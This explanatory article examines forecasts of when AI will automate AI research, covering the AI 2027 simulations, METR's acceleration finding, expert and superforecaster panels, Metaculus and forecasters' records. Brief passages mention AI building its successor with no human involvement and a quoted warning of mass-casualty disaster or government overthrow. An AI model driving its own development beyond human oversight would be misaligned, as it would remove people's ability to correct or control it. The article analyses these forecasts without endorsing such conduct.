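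Public releases will be the best check on METR's finding. If Anthropic's internal models are improving at 29 points a year, its public models should start improving that fast too, unless the gap between the two keeps growing. If the best public score is still rising by about 15 points a year in late 2027, either companies are holding back much better models or AECI was a misleading measure of progress in 2026.

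Results from other companies would help identify the cause. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also use AI heavily in their research, so if AI sped up Anthropic, they should speed up as well. If only Anthropic sped up, the cause would more likely be a discovery by its own researchers or a period of catching up. A slowdown everywhere would be ambiguous, because companies might have slowed down on purpose, as Amodei asked the industry to do in September.

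## How are probabilities assigned to the scenarios?

Forecasters rarely put a probability on the pace of AI research. Most give a date for a milestone, such as AI that can do all AI research, so a reader who wants the odds of self-sustaining progress also needs the probability that the milestone would lead to it. For example, if a forecaster gives full automation a 30% chance by the end of 2028, and a 50% chance of then making progress self-sustaining, the probability of both is 15%. Another forecaster could accept the 30% but think research gets harder so quickly that the second probability is only 10%, which gives 3%.

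The initial probability for each scenario comes mostly from published forecasts. Some forecasters simulate a trend, some weigh the evidence themselves, and some organisations combine the answers of a panel.

### Simulating a trend

For *AI 2027*, Lifland and Jurkovic simulated when AI would become a superhuman coder. They started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of about 4.5 months. They were unsure of most quantities in the model, so they gave each of these a range. For the doubling time, they put an 80% chance on a value between 2.5 and 9 months. The simulation draws one value from each range, calculates when the horizon reaches the required length, and repeats this many times. If a superhuman coder arrives before 2028 in 40% of the runs, the model's probability of that is 40%.

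Lifland and Jurkovic also assigned probabilities to how the doubling time would change. Lifland put 45% on exponential growth, 45% on faster growth and 10% on slower growth. Jurkovic's weights were 50%, 40% and 10%. The dates in this table use only the central values and count from March 2025.

| Time per doubling | Lifland's weight | Jurkovic's weight | Horizon reaches 250 hours (Jurkovic's threshold) | Horizon reaches 20,000 hours (Lifland's threshold) |
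|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 45% | 50% | Late 2028 | Spring 2031 |
| Falls by 10% each time | 45% | 40% | Summer 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| Rises by 10% each time | 10% | 10% | Early 2031 | Early 2039 |

The full model adds about four months to these dates for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one month because companies' internal models are ahead of their public ones. It also moves the dates earlier to account for AI speeding up research along the way.

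Lifland's threshold is 80 times Jurkovic's. With exponential growth, the higher threshold delays the coder by more than two years, but with faster growth it adds only about eight months. Under faster growth, each doubling takes less time than the last, and all of them together would take at most 45 months, so the horizon would pass any threshold by the end of 2028. The weight given to faster growth therefore has a large effect on the forecast, but there was little evidence for such growth. Lifland and Jurkovic cited METR's finding that doubling times had halved in 2024, which was based on only a few models, and the argument that long tasks differ less from one another than short ones do.

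In April 2025, this model gave both of them a median of 2027. In May, Lifland changed the model in response to feedback, and his median moved to 2029, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2052.

### Adding up the gaps

Their second model started from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning tasks on which METR had recorded people's scores after up to eight hours of work. Lifland and Jurkovic extended the trend in AI scores and projected that AI would match the best people's scores in 2026. They then listed the abilities such an AI would still lack and estimated how many months each would take to develop at the 2024 pace of progress. Professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch made their own estimates.

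| Missing ability | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks | 18 months | 16 months | 12.7 months |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests that somebody else supplies | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Speed and cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything they had not thought of | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
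| Rough total | 43 | 33 | 75 |

This model gave median dates of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for the FutureSearch forecasters, although they largely agreed about the trend in task length. The FutureSearch forecasters expected AI to master long tasks sooner than the other two did. Their median is later mostly because they thought AI would take much longer to handle large codebases and to work without ready-made tests.

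The model then shortened the gaps to allow for help from AI. This step contained a coding error that the authors disclosed in December 2025. Suppose AI makes research 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast by the end. The code was meant to interpolate the *extra* speed, from 0.1 to 7.5, which makes research 1.87 times as fast at the halfway point. Instead, it interpolated the whole multiplier, which gives 3.06.

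Lifland's final forecast had a median of 2030, two or three years later than his two simulations gave, because he adjusted for factors that the simulations left out, such as geopolitics and the wider economy.

### Later models

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced both methods with a single model that covers progress from the automation of coding to AI far beyond human ability. Its new forecast for full coding automation was three to five years later than the old model's, partly because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

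The new model tracks *effective compute*, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. If a company doubles its computing power and its algorithms need half as much for the same result, its effective compute grows fourfold. The AI Futures Project used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need. The model treats research taste as a separate ability, so AI can take over coding years before it can choose experiments well.

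In early 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR published a simpler version with eight parameters, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. In his model, the share of research that AI can do rises smoothly with effective compute. He left out time horizons and did not treat research taste as a separate skill. His median date for AI doing more than 99% of AI research was late 2032. Because the model is so small, it is easy to see which assumption drives the result. But it can't represent a world in which AI does all the coding while people still choose the experiments, which is close to what several AI companies describe today.

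### Individual judgement

In early 2026, Ryan Greenblatt raised his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. Writing for Redwood Research, he said Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had both been well above his expectations, but he did not update much on this because some models are bound to be large jumps. Then Claude Opus 4.6 exceeded his expectations again, and his own experiments with very large software projects went better than he had predicted. Moving from 15% to 30% multiplies the odds by about 2.4, so in effect he judged all this evidence to be about 2.4 times as likely if full automation was coming by the end of 2028 as if it was not.

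In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave about a 30% chance by 2027, and about 60% by the end of 2028, that an AI system would build its successor with no human involvement. If the first figure covers all of 2027, these estimates imply about a 43% chance of it happening in 2028, given that it hasn't happened earlier. Clark and Greenblatt looked at similar evidence about coding and research skills, but Clark's figure for the end of 2028 is about twice Greenblatt's. One reason is that Greenblatt thinks research depends more on taste. Clark can also see Anthropic's unpublished results, though he has a financial interest in the company's success.

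One way to make a probability judgement more rigorous is to identify what would have to happen before the scenario could occur. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restates Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" precisely enough to be proved wrong, then works out what progress up to 2027 would have to look like for the forecast to come true. It gives the forecast about a 6% chance.

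Individual estimates can be less stable than they look. A commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), discussing the AI Futures Project's April forecasts, gave early 2031 as a median for full automation, with a 25% chance by mid-2028. The commenter also claimed to hold a view between those of two of the forecasters. After thinking more carefully, but without any new evidence, the commenter withdrew that claim and moved towards slightly later dates.

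### Panels and forecasting sites

A panel can balance out individual quirks, but only if its members understand the question in the same way. In August 2025, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* described a pilot survey that METR ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. The survey is one of the few to ask directly about the pace of progress. The participants were eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten "superforecasters", who had unusually accurate records on general forecasting questions.

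Both groups of forecasters estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration before 2029. METR defined this as a two-year period in which effective compute multiplies by at least as much as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The definition includes growth from spending more on computers, so an acceleration could in principle qualify without any help from AI. However, they thought a large acceleration in physical computing power was unlikely, and that progress in the techniques companies apply after the main training run was most likely to speed up.

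| Condition | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers at open-ended projects that take a month | 20.5% | 18% |

If AI succeeded on month-long projects, the superforecasters' odds would rise by a factor of about 2.5, while the experts' would hardly change. Both groups thought they would learn little from AI beating people on the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, because many of them already expected it by 2027. If a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts would consider a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters would still doubt it. Those superforecasters assign a low probability to acceleration even if research is automated, so an earlier date for automation would not raise their odds of self-sustaining progress very much.

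METR warns that the sample was small and that participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude on some questions. With eight experts, one changed answer can noticeably move the median.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its larger expert panel a broader question in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If AGI arrives by then, the median year is 2050 among the experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

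Metaculus is a website that combines the forecasts of anyone who signs up. By July 2026, about 1,800 people had used it to forecast when "weakly general AI" would arrive, and their median forecast was August 2028. About 1,900 had forecast when the "first general AI system" would arrive, with a median of October 2032. The second question has harder tests, including a robotics task that an AI would not need to pass to automate AI research.

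Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in 2025, but the interviews did not produce a comparable median. Such interviews are more useful for showing why people disagree.

### The revisions of November 2026

The *AI 2027* team moved its main forecast to 2027 five days after METR reported that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately and substantially slows development. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work (TED-AI) will arrive before 2028.

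Only three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project and had the team's shortest timelines, had put a 50% chance on a SAR arriving before 2029. In a post that Zvi quotes, Lifland says his median had been about 2030.

The team calculated from METR's figures that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. They then estimated the date of a SAR in several ways:

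| Method | Date of a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each capability point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson, which assumes that better software alone can sustain the loop | Some time in 2027 |
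| Keep only the simulated histories that match a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first four rows leave out further acceleration from automation, which would make the dates earlier. Several of these rows depend on Anthropic's own ratings or its employees' guesses, which may be too high. Because the methods share this evidence, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among six independent forecasts would be. If METR overestimated AI's share of the speedup, several of the dates would move later.

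The last method uses the existing model but discards the runs that turned out wrong. If 4% of 10,000 runs had such a speedup, about 400 would be left, and their median date would be the new forecast. When the team also required a speedup of only 1.2 times in May, the forecast moved later, because the speedup grew more slowly between May and November in the remaining runs than in most of the 400.

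This procedure assumes that the model was right and that one of its less likely outcomes occurred. But an observation that was very unlikely under the model is also evidence that the model is wrong. Suppose that before November there was a 10% chance that the model was badly wrong, and that a 1.7-fold speedup had a 30% chance if it was and a 4% chance if it was not. After the speedup, the chance that the model is badly wrong rises to 45%. Lifland and colleagues looked for possible faults in the model but reached no strong conclusion about what they were. This is a reason to trust the February date less, and their own forecasts allow for later dates.

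### Who moved, and who did not?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on OpenAI's board, also warned of very rapid progress. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him, speaking for himself, as seeing a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of the government's overthrow. His statement forecasts harm rather than a research milestone and gives no numerical probability, so it can't be converted into a date for a SAR. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, by which she meant that a simple extrapolation would give that result.

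Zvi agrees that a SAR could arrive in 2027 but puts the chance somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised but not shocked if nobody slowed down and nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks many of the November revisions came late, because the companies had been describing their internal acceleration for months. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

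The best reason to shift the probabilities less than the AI Futures Project did came from OpenAI later in November. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI measured its models' progress using a method similar to METR's and found that the pace had increased only slightly. Yet many of its employees were using AI resources worth tens of thousands of dollars a day. Heavy use with little acceleration is expected under the on-trend scenario. OpenAI's models may speed up later, or Anthropic may have found better ways to use AI in research, but the result weakens the case that AI was the main cause of Anthropic's doubling. Naam is also unconvinced, because AI's time horizons on real work at OpenAI and Google are so short.

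### Why do the medians run from 2027 to 2050?

Most of the range comes from people answering different questions.

| Forecast | Milestone | Condition | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can take over all AI research | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | None | August 2028 |
| Kwa, early 2026 | AI does over 99% of AI research | Growth in computing power and algorithms continues | Late 2032 |
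| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | None | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | It arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | The same | The same | 2050 |

An AI could meet the first milestone and still be far from the last, because a system that only designs and trains models does not have to outperform nine out of ten lawyers, therapists or head teachers. The delay between the two depends on how far skill at AI research carries over to other work. Lifland and colleagues think the delay would be short, so their dates for the two are close together. A forecaster who thinks AI would need separate data for every occupation, and that this data would be slow to gather, could accept their date for a SAR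 and still expect the last milestone around 2050.

Both forecasts are conditional, which makes their dates earlier. Lifland and colleagues exclude the possibility of a deliberate slowdown, and the Forecasting Research Institute's medians exclude the chance that AGI does not arrive this century. If we accept the panel's 80% chance that AGI arrives this century, a conditional median of 2050 implies only a 40% overall chance by 2050, so the overall median is later.

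Timing explains some of the remaining difference. The panel answered about six months before METR's report on Anthropic, and the Metaculus medians are from July. Some of those forecasters have probably changed their estimates since then, though OpenAI's results are a reason not to change them much.

People who answered the same question on the same day would still disagree if they had different models of research. METR's pilot survey covered four extreme events, including a global disaster on the scale of COVID and a halving or doubling of the world's energy use in one year. The experts' median was above 18% for each event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when they assumed a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. The experts mostly took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived. The superforecasters were split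 on this, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the extreme outcomes. Even if the two groups agreed about the pace of research, much of their disagreement about its consequences would therefore remain.

### How good is the record?

Over the past 18 months, most forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with actual progress over that period. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd says he underestimated progress too.

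This is a reason to suspect that the superforecasters' dates are too late. It is weaker evidence about acceleration, because a person can predict next year's test scores by extending a trend without knowing whether automated research will change it. However, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Annual test results can therefore give early information about whose dates are more realistic. On one of the tests in Epoch AI's review, forecasters predicted a higher score than any model reached, although faults in the test or chance may explain the difference.

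Kokotajlo has the best-known individual forecasting record. In 2021 he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year account of AI's future. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes it as largely right and lists some misses. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that had not appeared by 2025.

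The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* records Kokotajlo's past forecasts for AGI. His median was roughly 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by November 2020, 2029 in 2021 and 2027 by December 2022. The first two are rough conversions from a single probability, and the 2030 date was for a "point of no return" rather than AGI. If a forecaster's dates always move in the same direction, the next change is predictable and they should have made it already. Kokotajlo's have since moved both ways. By late 2025 he didn't expect an automated coder until late 2029, and in April 2026 he brought that forward to mid-2028.

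That April revision included an assessment of *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so that two years of the story would take just over three. In November the team had calculated that the speedup from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. The 65% figure covers the scenario's predictions as a whole, while the November figure covers only the speedup, which METR could estimate only roughly. Naam's comparison with real work gives a much worse assessment than either. *AI 2027* has therefore been too fast on most measures so far, but it may have been too slow on the speedup from AI, which matters most for self-sustaining progress. The AI Futures Project was assessing its own scenario in both cases, so an independent assessment would be more convincing.

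The model's 4% is hard to grade on its own, because a good forecaster who makes 25 separate predictions at 4% should expect one to come true. But the model was built to predict this quantity, and the team had changed its assumptions about it less than a year before. In December 2025, the team lengthened its timelines because it expected less help from AI before full automation. If METR is right about Anthropic, that change was a mistake.

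Good technical forecasts may also matter less in future. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, found that the technical predictions in *What 2026 Looks Like* mostly held up, including the size of the largest training run in 2024, but that its political and cultural predictions mostly did not. Nardo argues that politics and economics will increasingly determine what happens to AI, and that methods such as extrapolating a straight line do not work in those areas. The forecasts of a SAR in 2027 assume that companies and governments will not deliberately slow down. Whether they will is a political question, and this group of forecasters has been worst at answering questions of that kind.
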